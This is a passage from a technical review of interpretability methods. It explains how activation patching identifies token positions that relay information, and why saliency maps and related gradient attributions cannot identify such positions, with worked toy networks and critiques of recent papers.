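The losses from intervening on single positions add up to less than the loss from intervening on them jointly, whereas in a strict chain they would add up to more. At least some positions must therefore receive the signal from a source other than the preceding fragment, presumably the first fragment itself. Busigin and Pinter describe the moving windows as consistent with the signal passing from one fragment to the next, but they also speak of parallel relay paths, which fits this result better. Path patching from position 2 to position 3 could show how much of the signal travels along the chain.

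The experiments on middle positions measured only canonicity, a similarity between hidden states, so they do not show how often a corrupted relay changes the predicted next token. Canonicity does correlate with the model's predictions, however. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token matched the one for the intact word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent in the lowest fifth. Patching the layer 1 attention output in two-token words also raised this agreement from 3.5 to 27.6 per cent.

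The conditions were also artificial because the fragments appeared without a surrounding sentence and came from words that the model normally processes whole. Rare words and names, which the model has to assemble from fragments in ordinary use, have no intact version for comparison. Busigin and Pinter found the two stages, attention followed by an MLP, in all twelve models they tested, but they did not add noise to middle positions in that replication.

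### Rules and bindings

In the examples so far, the mediating positions carried the content of an earlier word. A position can also carry a relation between words, and whether an experiment detects that relation depends on the choice of prompts.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B short sequences of arbitrary tokens. Two complete examples followed either the pattern ABA or the pattern ABB, and the model had to finish a third. It was right 95 per cent of the time. The researchers then compared one prompt with two different partners. With a single example and invented words, the design looks like this:

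| Prompt | Example | To complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | cat dog cat | sun cup | sun |
| Rule changed | dog cat cat | cup sun | sun |
| Tokens changed | cat dog cat | cup sun | cup |

In the rule-changing pair, the third word of the example is "cat" in both prompts, but it repeats the first word in one prompt and the second word in the other. If patching the state at the third word changes the answer, that state must contain something about which earlier word it repeats.

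The right answer is "sun" in both prompts because the rule and the order of the last two words both change, and the two changes cancel. The total effect is therefore close to zero if the model answers correctly. Patching can still reveal a mediator. Moving only the rule from the second prompt into the first should make the model apply ABB to "sun cup" and answer "cup". Yang and colleagues measured the shift towards this answer in logits rather than as a percentage of the total effect, which would be meaningless when that effect is near zero.

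With the rule-changing pair, effects appeared in early layers at the third word of each example and in intermediate layers at the last position. With the token-changing pair, effects appeared at the last position in still later layers. The last position thus holds two mediators, one for the rule in intermediate layers and one for the word to produce in later layers, and each pair of prompts reveals only one of them.

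In the token-changing pair, the two prompts are identical up to the words to complete, so the causal mask guarantees identical states, and therefore no effect, at the examples. The effect at the third word in the rule-changing pair is the informative result. Attention patterns support it, since the heads involved attend from the third word to whichever earlier word it repeats.

The mediation scores are averaged over both rules and come from 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly. The published maps set negative scores to zero, so they could hide positions that work against the answer. Yang and colleagues also switched off the strongest heads of each kind, and the probability of the right answer fell rapidly to zero. This shows the model needs these heads for the task, but switching off a whole head does not test individual positions.

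Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, repeated the rule experiment in models the size of GPT-2 small, which they trained from scratch on such sequences. The main effect was in layer 1, again at the third word of the example. They also found an effect at the last word of the prompt but did not count it as evidence, because that word differs between the two prompts.

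They also tried to change the rule without using the states of a particular second prompt. They averaged the state at the third word over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, and added the difference between the averages to the state in a new prompt, at every layer at once. In models trained with at least 500 different tokens, the share of prompts on which the model then gave the answer required by the other rule (the flip rate) was close to 100 per cent. With 100 tokens, the flip rate was only 5 per cent when the models first reached 95 per cent accuracy, and it rose sharply when training continued long after that.

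Two models can therefore perform equally well while only one of them responds to this intervention. But a low flip rate does not prove that the third position carries nothing. The added vector is the same for all words, so it cannot flip the answer if the model encodes the rule differently for each pair of words. Patching between matched prompts could also detect that kind of mediator.

Li and Webb's second task requires the model to remember which attribute belongs to which person. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice", the right answer is "friendly". Again there are two partner prompts:

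| Prompt | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Alice friendly Bob tall Alice | friendly |
| Pairs reordered | Bob tall Alice friendly Alice | friendly |
| Attributes exchanged | Alice tall Bob friendly Alice | tall |

The last "Alice" is the same token in all three prompts. If its state records that Alice belongs to the first pair, moving that state from the original prompt into the reordered one should make the model answer "tall", the attribute in the reordered prompt's first pair. If the state instead contains the attribute itself, moving that state into the third prompt should make the model answer "friendly".

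Both effects occurred, but at different depths. The reordered pair produced an effect at the last "Alice" in layer 0, mainly in two heads. When the attributes were exchanged, heads at the same position had effects across layers 2 to 6, strongest in layers 3 to 5. The model appears to first find which pair the name belongs to and later fetch the attribute.

These results do not identify a mediating position in the strict sense, because the last "Alice" is also where the model produces its answer. Exchanging the attributes also had a large effect at the attribute positions in layer 0, but those positions hold the words that were changed. The experiment separates two steps at one position, and a researcher who used only one pair of prompts could have reported only one of them.

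### Editing written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought), it creates many token positions between the question and the answer, and any of them could be a mediating position. Unlike a comma, these tokens are chosen by the model, so a change in the question can alter the tokens themselves as well as the hidden states above them.

An experimenter can therefore intervene in two ways. The first is to replace a token in the text, which makes the model recompute every state at that position and after it. This can show that the answer depends on the text. The second is to patch a hidden state while leaving the text unchanged. Only patching can show that a position carries information beyond its own token.

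In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B to work through long multiplication problems and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. They then changed one number in the model's written working, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They counted an edit as successful if the model arrived at exactly the result that follows from the altered number.

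In one example, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7. The first step is 3 × 7 = 21, which gives the digit 1 and a carry of 2. Zhu and colleagues changed this carry to 4. The next step then became 63 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451. It used the changed carry in the text rather than recalculating it.

Edits succeeded less often in multiplication than in the grid problem. The largest group of failures involved shortcuts. For example, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000. The next written digit changed as it should, but the result of the line did not, apparently because the model had copied 7967 instead of assembling the result from its digits.

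A successful edit shows that setting the written number to a chosen value changes the outcome. It does not measure how much of the effect of changing the question passes through that number. Measuring that would require taking the number from the working of a second multiplication problem and inserting it into the first. The edit also does not separate the effects of hidden states from those of text, because the model writes new numbers after the changed one and reads those too.

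Zhu and colleagues also trained models on written working that kept the numbers and symbols but left out words such as "carry". Accuracy hardly changed, so the words are unnecessary for solving the task. This is weak evidence about their role in the original model, because a model trained without the words has to use other positions even if the original model relied on them.

### Patching the states of reasoning tokens

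*Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) compared a prompt that contains reasoning with one that goes straight from the question to the answer. At each layer, the researchers replaced the hidden states at the reasoning tokens with states from the shorter prompt and measured the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning.

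If $\Delta_R$ is the fall from patching the reasoning and $\Delta_C$ the average fall from the control patches, their mediation index for a layer is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_R - \Delta_C)}{\Delta_R + \Delta_C},$$

with small minimum values to prevent division by numbers near zero. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5. So do falls of 0.06 and 0.02. The index therefore shows how much more damage the patch does at reasoning positions than elsewhere, and not what share of the total effect they carry.

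On 20 questions from StrategyQA, which require several steps of reasoning from general knowledge, the average index ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was specially trained in reasoning, scored 0.082, and the larger phi-4 scored 0.0065. On 20 school mathematics problems, DialoGPT-large's index ranged from 0 on five problems to 0.868 on one. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues think low values may mean that a model bypasses its written reasoning.

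The numbers are weak evidence for that claim:

- **Source of the text.** The models did not write the reasoning. For StrategyQA it consisted of facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset. In a third test, on common misconceptions, the longer prompt added little more than "Let's think step by step". An index near zero there says nothing about reasoning, because there was none to patch.
- **Alignment.** The researchers copied states between the same position numbers, although the prompts differ in length. The fortieth token may be part of a fact in one prompt and part of the answer, or absent, in the other. The patch therefore mixes the loss of the reasoning with the damage from inserting an unrelated state.
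- **Control positions.** Both prompts begin with the same question, so the causal mask makes the states there identical, and patching them cannot lower the score. Only random positions after the reasoning can contribute to the control. Its size depends on how many of them the draw happens to include.
- **Reporting.** The results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are the same in every column, down to the layer numbers, which suggests an error in at least one row.

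Even with better prompts, a low index could not by itself identify a bypass, because a patch in a late layer misses any information that earlier layers have already moved from the reasoning to the answer's position. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Patching the states at every layer of each reasoning position would be a better test.

Another approach moves a hidden state to a different position. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) runs a model twice on the same question, once with written reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. It then inserts the hidden state from one reasoning token at the last position of the answer-only prompt, in the same layer. If the model now answers correctly, that state contained enough information to produce the answer from the new position.

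Transplanting a reasoning token's entire hidden state to the position where the answer is produced tests what information the state contains, but not whether or how that information reached the answer in the original run. In that run, later positions could read the reasoning token only through attention, and they may have taken only part of its state or none of it. The transplant skips that step. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which applies the method to LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, includes questions on which the written reasoning ended in a wrong answer, because a state from such reasoning can still yield the right one after the transplant. When it does, the information was present at the reasoning token, but the original run did not turn it into a correct answer.

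Patching reasoning tokens in place avoids this problem but produces a very large number of scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches attention head outputs from a clean run into a corrupted one at every generated token, and pools the results by part of speech to reduce noise. Pooling can show, for example, that a head tends to matter at nouns, but not that a particular noun relayed an intermediate result. Opposite effects at different nouns may also cancel. Haklay and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in circuit searches that added up scores across positions.

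## What a saliency map measures, and why it cannot identify a mediating position

Mapping the film sentence in a twelve-layer model by activation patching takes 156 patched runs for each pair of prompts, one for each position at each layer. A saliency map takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however long the prompt is, and gives every token a score, including the comma. That score cannot show whether the comma relays the opinion, because a model that relays the opinion through the comma and a model that does not can have exactly the same saliency map.

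### Three scores for an input token

Saliency maps came from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) began with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated it near a given image with a linear function. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. If a pixel has a large derivative, a small change to it changes the score a lot.

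For a token, whose gradient is a vector, a common way to get a single score is to take the length of that vector:

$$S_i = \left\| \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} \right\|.$$

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses this score for language models and proves that it equals the largest effect on the output, per unit of change, that any very small change to the embedding of token $i$ can have. The plain gradient therefore measures how much a slight change to this token could affect the output.

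Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the input itself:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}.$$

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses two investments to explain the difference between the gradient and gradient times input. Over ten years, each dollar grows to 1.05 dollars in the first investment and 10 dollars in the second, so the gradients are 1.05 and 10. An extra dollar would earn more in the second. But if an investor has already put 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first supplies 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. Gradient times input measures this contribution, compared with an input of zero. In a nonlinear network it is only an estimate, because the gradient may change as the input goes to zero.

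Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over the whole distance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image or embeddings of zero, and move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

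In the earlier example of $x^2$, the average gradient between 1 and 3 is 4, so integrated gradients gives 2 × 4 = 8, which is the actual rise. In general, the method divides the change in output from the baseline among the inputs, so their scores add up to the whole change, a property called completeness. In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

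Networks A and B from the earlier comparison show what the three scores look like. A passes most of the effect of $x_1$ through the comma's hidden state $h$, while B passes all of it directly to the output. With all three inputs at 1, both networks have these scores:

| Score | "great" ($x_1$) | comma ($x_2$) | last token ($x_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
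| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline "terrible" | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows agree because the networks are linear and the inputs are 1. The last row uses the corrupted prompt as the baseline, which seems the natural choice for studying the swap of "terrible" for "great". The comma is the same token in both prompts, so $x_2 - x'_2 = 0$ and its score is zero whatever the network does. With this baseline, integrated gradients gives a score of zero to every position that could pass the same-token control.

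### The gradient adds up every route

The chain rule shows where the information about the comma goes. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, write the gradient of an output $y$ with respect to any earlier node $x$ as a sum over paths, a result they credit to Bauer (1974):

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \sum_{\text{paths } \pi} \; \prod_{e \in \pi} w_e.$$

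Here each $\pi$ is a path from $x$ to $y$, and $w_e$ is the derivative along one edge $e$ of that path. In network A, $x_1$ has two paths to the output. The path through the comma contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and the direct path contributes 1. In network B, the direct path contributes 7 and nothing passes through the comma. The saliency of $x_1$ is therefore 7 in both networks.

The comma's score of 0.3 comes from the path that starts at its embedding, which contributes 0.1 × 3 in both networks. The 6 units that pass through the comma in A start at "great", so they count towards the score of "great". On the grid of positions and layers, an input saliency map covers only the row of embeddings, while a relay passes information along in the rows above.

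Merging the routes also makes gradients fast to compute. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for this, starts at the output and works backwards. At each node it stores the output's sensitivity to that node, summed over every route from there to the output, and uses the stored value to compute the sensitivities of earlier nodes. The time this takes grows with the number of edges, which grows far more slowly than the number of routes. Du and colleagues mention an earlier method that listed the routes one by one. It handled 40,000 routes in a two-layer network of an older type, but its inventors had to use an approximation for the transformer BERT.

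Du and colleagues keep the efficient algorithm but replace the addition with a maximum, so it returns the contribution of the strongest path. For "great", the strongest path contributes 6 in network A, where it runs through the comma, and 7 in network B, where it is direct. The derivatives along the edges therefore distinguish the two networks, but adding up the paths' contributions removes the distinction.

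Adding across paths can also make a word with strong effects look irrelevant. In the variant of network A whose two paths cancel, the gradient at "great" is zero. This correctly describes how the output responds to "great", but it does not reveal that the comma carries 6 units.

### Two networks with the same function

The example of A and B supports a general conclusion about what saliency can show. The argument has three premises and two steps:

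1. Networks A and B compute the same function, $y = 7x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.5x_3$.
2. When $x_1$ changes from 0 to 1, the comma's hidden state carries 6 of the 7 units of the effect in A and none in B.
3. A saliency score depends only on the function from inputs to output, together with the chosen input and baseline.
4. From 1 and 3, A and B have the same saliency map for every prompt.
5. From 2 and 4, any rule for reading mediating positions off a saliency map gives the same verdict on A and B, and so is wrong about at least one of them.

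Substituting the formula for $h$ into the formula for $y$ proves the first premise, and patching establishes the second. If an experimenter runs the "great" prompt but sets $h$ to its value from the "terrible" prompt, A's output falls from 7.8 to 1.8 and B's stays at 7.8.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. For the plain gradient, this premise follows from the definition of a derivative, which is the limit of $\bigl(y(x + \varepsilon) - y(x)\bigr)/\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0. This expression contains the outputs for two inputs and nothing about how the network computed them. Gradient times input adds only the input, and integrated gradients adds only the gradients at other inputs.

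As long as the third premise holds, no refinement of the saliency map can distinguish A from B, whether by averaging gradients over thousands of prompts, computing second derivatives, or training a classifier to predict mediating positions from saliency maps. Even a complete list of the outputs for every possible input would not show whether the comma is a relay.

Training can plausibly lead to different mechanisms for the same behaviour, even though two trained transformers rarely compute exactly the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network with more parameters than it needs may represent one function with several sets of weights, and that training may arrive at any of them, depending for instance on the random starting values. In a transformer with full attention, for example, the last position can read "great" directly or through a relay.

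Saliency could still be statistically linked to mediation. If researchers patched many models and found that the first comma after a highly salient adjective usually relays its sentiment, they could use saliency to guess where to look in the next model. That guess would rest on the patching results, and a new model might not follow the pattern even if its saliency map looked the same.

### Invariance as an axiom

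Sundararajan and colleagues consider the property in the third premise desirable. They call two networks functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for all inputs, and their axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give such networks identical scores. They define attribution as dividing credit for the output among the inputs, without reference to the implementation, so they see no reason for the credit to differ when two training runs produce the same function.

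The axiom is sensible for that purpose. An applicant who wants to know which entries on a form led to a rejection probably does not care which layer of the network combined them. But someone looking for a mediator needs the details that the axiom requires a method to ignore. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their conclusion, noting that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

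The axiom of implementation invariance also helps single out integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that the only methods satisfying completeness, implementation invariance and two further conditions are those that accumulate gradients along a path through input space from the baseline to the actual input. Among these methods, only the straight path used by integrated gradients always gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role and have the same values. A critic who rejects implementation invariance therefore cannot keep the full justification for the method.

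Several other popular methods share the property. *SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradients at many slightly noisy copies of the input, and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, both satisfy the axiom, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). A Shapley value is a measure from game theory of what each player contributes to a team. For an input token, it averages the change in output when the token joins a set $S$ of the other tokens, over all such sets:

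$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

Every term is an output of the whole model. In A and B, adding "great" raises the output by 7 whichever other tokens are present, so its Shapley value is 7 in both.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can divide credit differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these attributions somewhat subjective. Neither attribution depends on how a network computes the minimum.

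Deleting input tokens is an intervention, but it acts on the input. Ancona and colleagues set one input at a time to zero and record the fall in the output. Zeroing the comma's input lowers the output by 0.3 in both A and B, because $h$ still receives $x_1$ in A.

A researcher can also delete the comma from a transformer's input, which removes its whole column of hidden states. The answer may get worse because the comma was a relay, because it supplied a constant, or because the sentence now reads oddly. Even if the comma was a relay, the answer may stay correct because "start" or "and" takes over that role. Two models that give the same answers to all prompts of every length will also have the same deletion scores, so the same argument applies to deletion.

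### Scores from inside the network

The proof covers only scores that depend solely on the input-output function, so it does not rule out every method that uses the network's internals. Several obvious methods of this kind still fail to identify a mediating position.

The simplest alternative is to take the gradient with respect to the comma's hidden state instead of its embedding. Since $y$ contains the term $3h$, this gradient is 3 in A, in B, and in network C, where the comma supplies a constant of 5. It measures how strongly the output depends on the state but not whether the prompt changed the state. Swapping "terrible" for "great" changes $h$ by 2 in A and not at all in B or C.

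| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at $h$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Value of $h$ when $x_1 = 1$ | 2.1 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Gradient times activation | 6.3 | 0.3 | 15.3 |
| Effect of $x_1$ that passes through $h$ | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The size of a hidden-state gradient also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose a version of A stores ten times $h$ at the comma and later layers read it with a weight of 0.3 instead of 3. The comma still carries 6 units, but the gradient there is 0.3. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) shows that a whole transformer can be rescaled in the same way if the rescaling can also act on its skip connections, which carry each state forward. In a test on Qwen3.5-9B, doubling the residual stream from layer 20 onwards changed no logit by more than 0.000014, but it doubled a summary measure of the gradients from layer 19 to the final layer. Comparing raw gradients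 between layers can therefore be misleading even when the model's behaviour is fixed.

Multiplying the gradient by the activation (the value of the state) removes the dependence on scale. It also separates A from B, with scores of 6.3 and 0.3. But it gives C the highest score, 15.3, although the comma in C carries none of the effect. In a linear network, gradient times activation equals the damage from setting the state to zero, so it has the same flaw as zero ablation. Both count everything the state contributes, including the part that is the same under both prompts.

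This error can easily occur in real models. For example, the first token could score highly because of its massive activations, although it carries none of the effect when the changed word comes later. Attribution patching corrects the calculation by using the difference in the state between the two prompts instead of the state's full value.

### Propagation rules and attention weights

Some attribution methods replace the gradient with their own rules. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards, and each unit divides its share among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. DeepLIFT does the same with differences from a baseline. Both violate implementation invariance because they use ratios of finite changes where the chain rule requires derivatives.

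Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two networks built from ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ have equal outputs for every input. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both output 1. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks. DeepLIFT assigns the same scores for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. DeepLIFT scores can therefore show that two networks with the same function work differently.

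Despite this sensitivity, DeepLIFT and LRP do not test for mediation. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and the common form of LRP can both be written as a sum over paths, like the gradient, but with another factor in place of the derivative at each nonlinearity. Each input's score therefore still combines all its paths into one number. A linear network has no nonlinearities, and Ancona and colleagues prove that both methods then agree with gradient times input when the baseline is zero. The scores for A and B are again 7, 0.3 and 0.5, so neither method can distinguish the two networks between which the comma's role differs most.

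As the rules propagate scores back to the inputs, they also compute scores for hidden units, which an input map leaves out. With the "terrible" prompt as the baseline, DeepLIFT's score for $h$ is 3 × (2.1 − 0.1) = 6 in A and zero in B and C. The score correctly distinguishes A from B and C because it compares the hidden state under two prompts, and a map of input scores does not include that comparison.

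Attention weights describe movement between positions, but they do not identify a mediating position either. A heavy weight from "were" to the comma shows that a head reads the comma, but not that the comma's state differs between "great" and "terrible", that the head picks up the part that differs, or that later layers use it. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) add in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that one can often change the weights without much effect on the prediction.

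An attention map can also miss a token that matters. In the sentence about Mary and John, "went" helps the model by steering attention, and its influence would be easy to miss in a map of how strongly the last word attends to each earlier word. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, points out that by the later layers of a deep model, each position already contains information from many tokens. A weight on the comma therefore does not show which of those tokens the head is using. Combining weights across layers, as attention rollout does, estimates the connection between an input and the output but still does not compare the two prompts.

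### Flat regions and curvature

Networks A and B are linear, so their gradients have none of the usual faults. The gradient of 7 predicts the effect of the swap exactly, but we can't tell from it whether any of that effect passed through the comma. In real networks, the gradient can also be a poor guide to the total effect.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Integrated gradients correctly gives a score of 1, because it multiplies the change in $x$, which is 2, by the average gradient, which is 0.5 (the gradient is 1 over the first half of the interval and 0 over the second).

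Something similar may happen in a language model if several words in a review already make it certain that the review is positive. Changing any one of them slightly makes no difference, so the map is nearly blank. Pramanik and colleagues give the smooth function $\log(1 + e^z)$ as another example. At $z = -6$ its slope is about 0.0025, which predicts a rise of 0.02 when $z$ increases by 8, but the actual rise is 2.12.

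Their remedy, HETA, gives token $i$ the score

$$M_i \,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i),$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are chosen weights. $M_i$ follows attention from the token to the position that makes the prediction and takes the size of the value vectors into account. $S_i$ measures curvature, using the second derivatives of the log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. $I_i$ is the change in the predicted distribution when the experimenter masks the token.

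Curvature helps in a case such as $x^2$ at zero, where the slope is zero but the second derivative is 2. It helps less in the two examples above, because the flat part of the ReLU function has no curvature, and for $\log(1 + e^z)$ at −6, adding the second-order term raises the predicted change only from 0.02 to about 0.10. The masking term is better suited to such cases because it measures the effect of a large change to the input.

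Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on 2,000 passages that joined part of a story to a scientific text containing the answer to a question. A good method should give high scores to words in the scientific text. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, the next best method between 3.35 and 3.78, and integrated gradients between −0.41 and −0.28. These numbers are hard to interpret because the published definition makes each token's score a share of a total of 1, so methods with only positive scores, including HETA, should not exceed 1. The reported scores must use a different scale from the one described, though the ranking may still be correct.

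Even a perfect result on this test would show only which input words matter. The curvature and masking terms depend only on the input-output function, so they are the same in A and B. $M_i$ uses the model's internal attention, but it sums over the routes from each token to the prediction. HETA may therefore be a better saliency method but no better at finding relays.

### When removing the gradient direction removes nothing

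Gradients can also fail as a way to choose a direction inside a hidden state. Mazaheri studied how attention brings a fact, such as the language of a passage, to the position where a model answers a question about it. To test whether a direction in the hidden state carried that fact, Mazaheri removed the state's component along that direction and checked whether the answer changed. The gradient of the relevant word's logit seems an obvious choice of direction because the logit rises fastest along it.

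Removing the hidden state's component along the gradient has no effect, because that component is zero. Before a model computes its logits, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state to a standard size, so doubling the state leaves the logits unchanged. The slope of the logits in the direction of the state is therefore zero, which means that the gradient is perpendicular to the state.

For example, the state $h = (3, 4)$ has length 5, so normalising it gives (0.6, 0.8). If the logit is the first of these numbers, its gradient with respect to $h$ is (0.128, −0.096). Multiplying the gradient by $h$ term by term and adding gives 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so removing the gradient direction from $h$ leaves $h$ at (3, 4) and the logit at 0.6. Removing the direction (1, 0), along which the logit is measured after normalisation, changes $h$ to (0, 4) and the logit to 0.

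Mazaheri therefore used the direction the model would read if the normalisation were ignored. He had first patched in a hidden state from another passage, which often made the model answer according to that passage's language. Removing the direction at layer 39 lowered the rate of such answers by 11 to 19 percentage points, while removing an equal amount along a random direction changed it by at most about 1 point. An experimenter using the exact gradient would have found no change and might have concluded that the model did not use the fact.

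This result concerns directions within a state, not token positions, so it gives no reason to think that gradients vanish at the comma. But the same algebra implies that gradient times activation is exactly zero for the final state at the last position, even though patching that state restores the entire effect.

### What saliency does answer

Bau Lab's notes describe attribution as showing what the model used, "not how it was processed internally". That can still be very informative. Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2 a short description of a person and used attribution to find which words influenced its prediction of the person's politics. The logit of "liberal" was most sensitive to the word "Columbia", and the logit of "conservative" to "the South". This is good evidence of a bias in the model's behaviour, which is concerning whatever internal route produces it.

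Researchers can ask other questions about the same prompt by studying a different output. Liu and colleagues also measured which tokens affect the model's confidence. When the model continued a series of numbers from a chaotic system, the influential tokens were in earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. For a random walk, it relied mostly on recent values.

Liu and colleagues used the curvature of the Kullback–Leibler divergence to find which tokens affect the whole distribution over next words. This divergence, the usual measure of change in a distribution, is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so its gradient at the original prompt is zero for every token. They could obtain the curvature from a single backward pass because the formula for the softmax is known. Scores based on this measure and on confidence beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 tests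 across six models. The tests removed tokens from the input and observed the output, so they directly measured the effect that saliency is meant to measure.

Input scores can also sometimes reveal a fault in the model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules and found that several atoms had identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. They then examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms and bonds. They also found a model that treated the name "Charles" as a sign that a question had a yes-or-no answer.

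For the film sentence, a saliency map could show that the answer is sensitive to "great" but hardly to "film". That would help an experimenter decide which word to replace in the corrupted prompt. The experimenter would still have to compare the comma's hidden states in the two runs to find out whether the comma passes on information about the opinion.

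## Gradient methods that can trace mediators

Saliency maps miss mediating positions because they score only the inputs. A gradient taken inside the network can do better if one multiplies it by the change in the hidden state between the two prompts. For networks A, B and C, the product equals the effect that passes through the comma:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at $h$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
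| Change in $h$ between the prompts | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of $x_1$ that passes through $h$ | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The score for C is correct because the constant of 5 is present under both prompts and cancels in the subtraction. Rescaling also leaves the score unchanged. In the version of A that stores ten times $h$, the gradient falls to 0.3 but the change rises to 20, so the product is still 6. The proof that no saliency map can separate A from B does not apply to this score, because the score depends on hidden states, which can differ between networks with the same outputs.

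### Attribution patching

In a nonlinear network the product is only an estimate. Let $F(h)$ be the output of the clean run when the experimenter sets one node to $h$ and the model recomputes everything after it. Noising measures the fall from $F(h_{\text{clean}})$ to $F(h_{\text{corr}})$ exactly. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces $F$ with a straight line that has the same slope at the clean state:

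$$F(h_{\text{clean}}) - F(h_{\text{corr}}) \approx (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corr}})^\top \, \nabla F(h_{\text{clean}}).$$

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for language models in 2022, multiplies the change in each number of the state vector by its gradient and adds up the results. If the prompt changes one part of the vector and later layers use only another part, the score is correctly zero.

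For denoising, the gradient comes from the corrupted run instead. The invented film figures, in which noising the comma gave 4 and denoising gave 2, show why this matters. The formula

$$y = -2 + a + 2m + 2am$$

reproduces all four outputs, where $a$ is 1 for the "great" prompt and $m$ is 1 if the comma's state comes from that prompt. The gradient with respect to $m$ is $2 + 2a$, which is 4 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupted run. The change in $m$ is 1, so both estimates are exactly right. Interaction between the comma and its bypass therefore causes no error by itself. Errors arise when the output curves as the comma's own state changes, for example if $y$ contained $m^2$.

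Gradient methods need less compute than exact patching. One backward pass gives the gradient at every node, so two forward passes and one backward pass score all nodes for a pair of prompts. Exact patching needs a separate run for each node. That is feasible for the 156 cells of the film sentence, but Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, treating each neuron at each position as a separate node.

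Researchers rank the nodes by their estimated effects and then patch the top ones. Underestimating a node's effect is more serious than overestimating it, because an overestimate wastes only one run, whereas an underestimated node may rank too low to be patched.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which attribution patching gives a low score to a node with a large effect.

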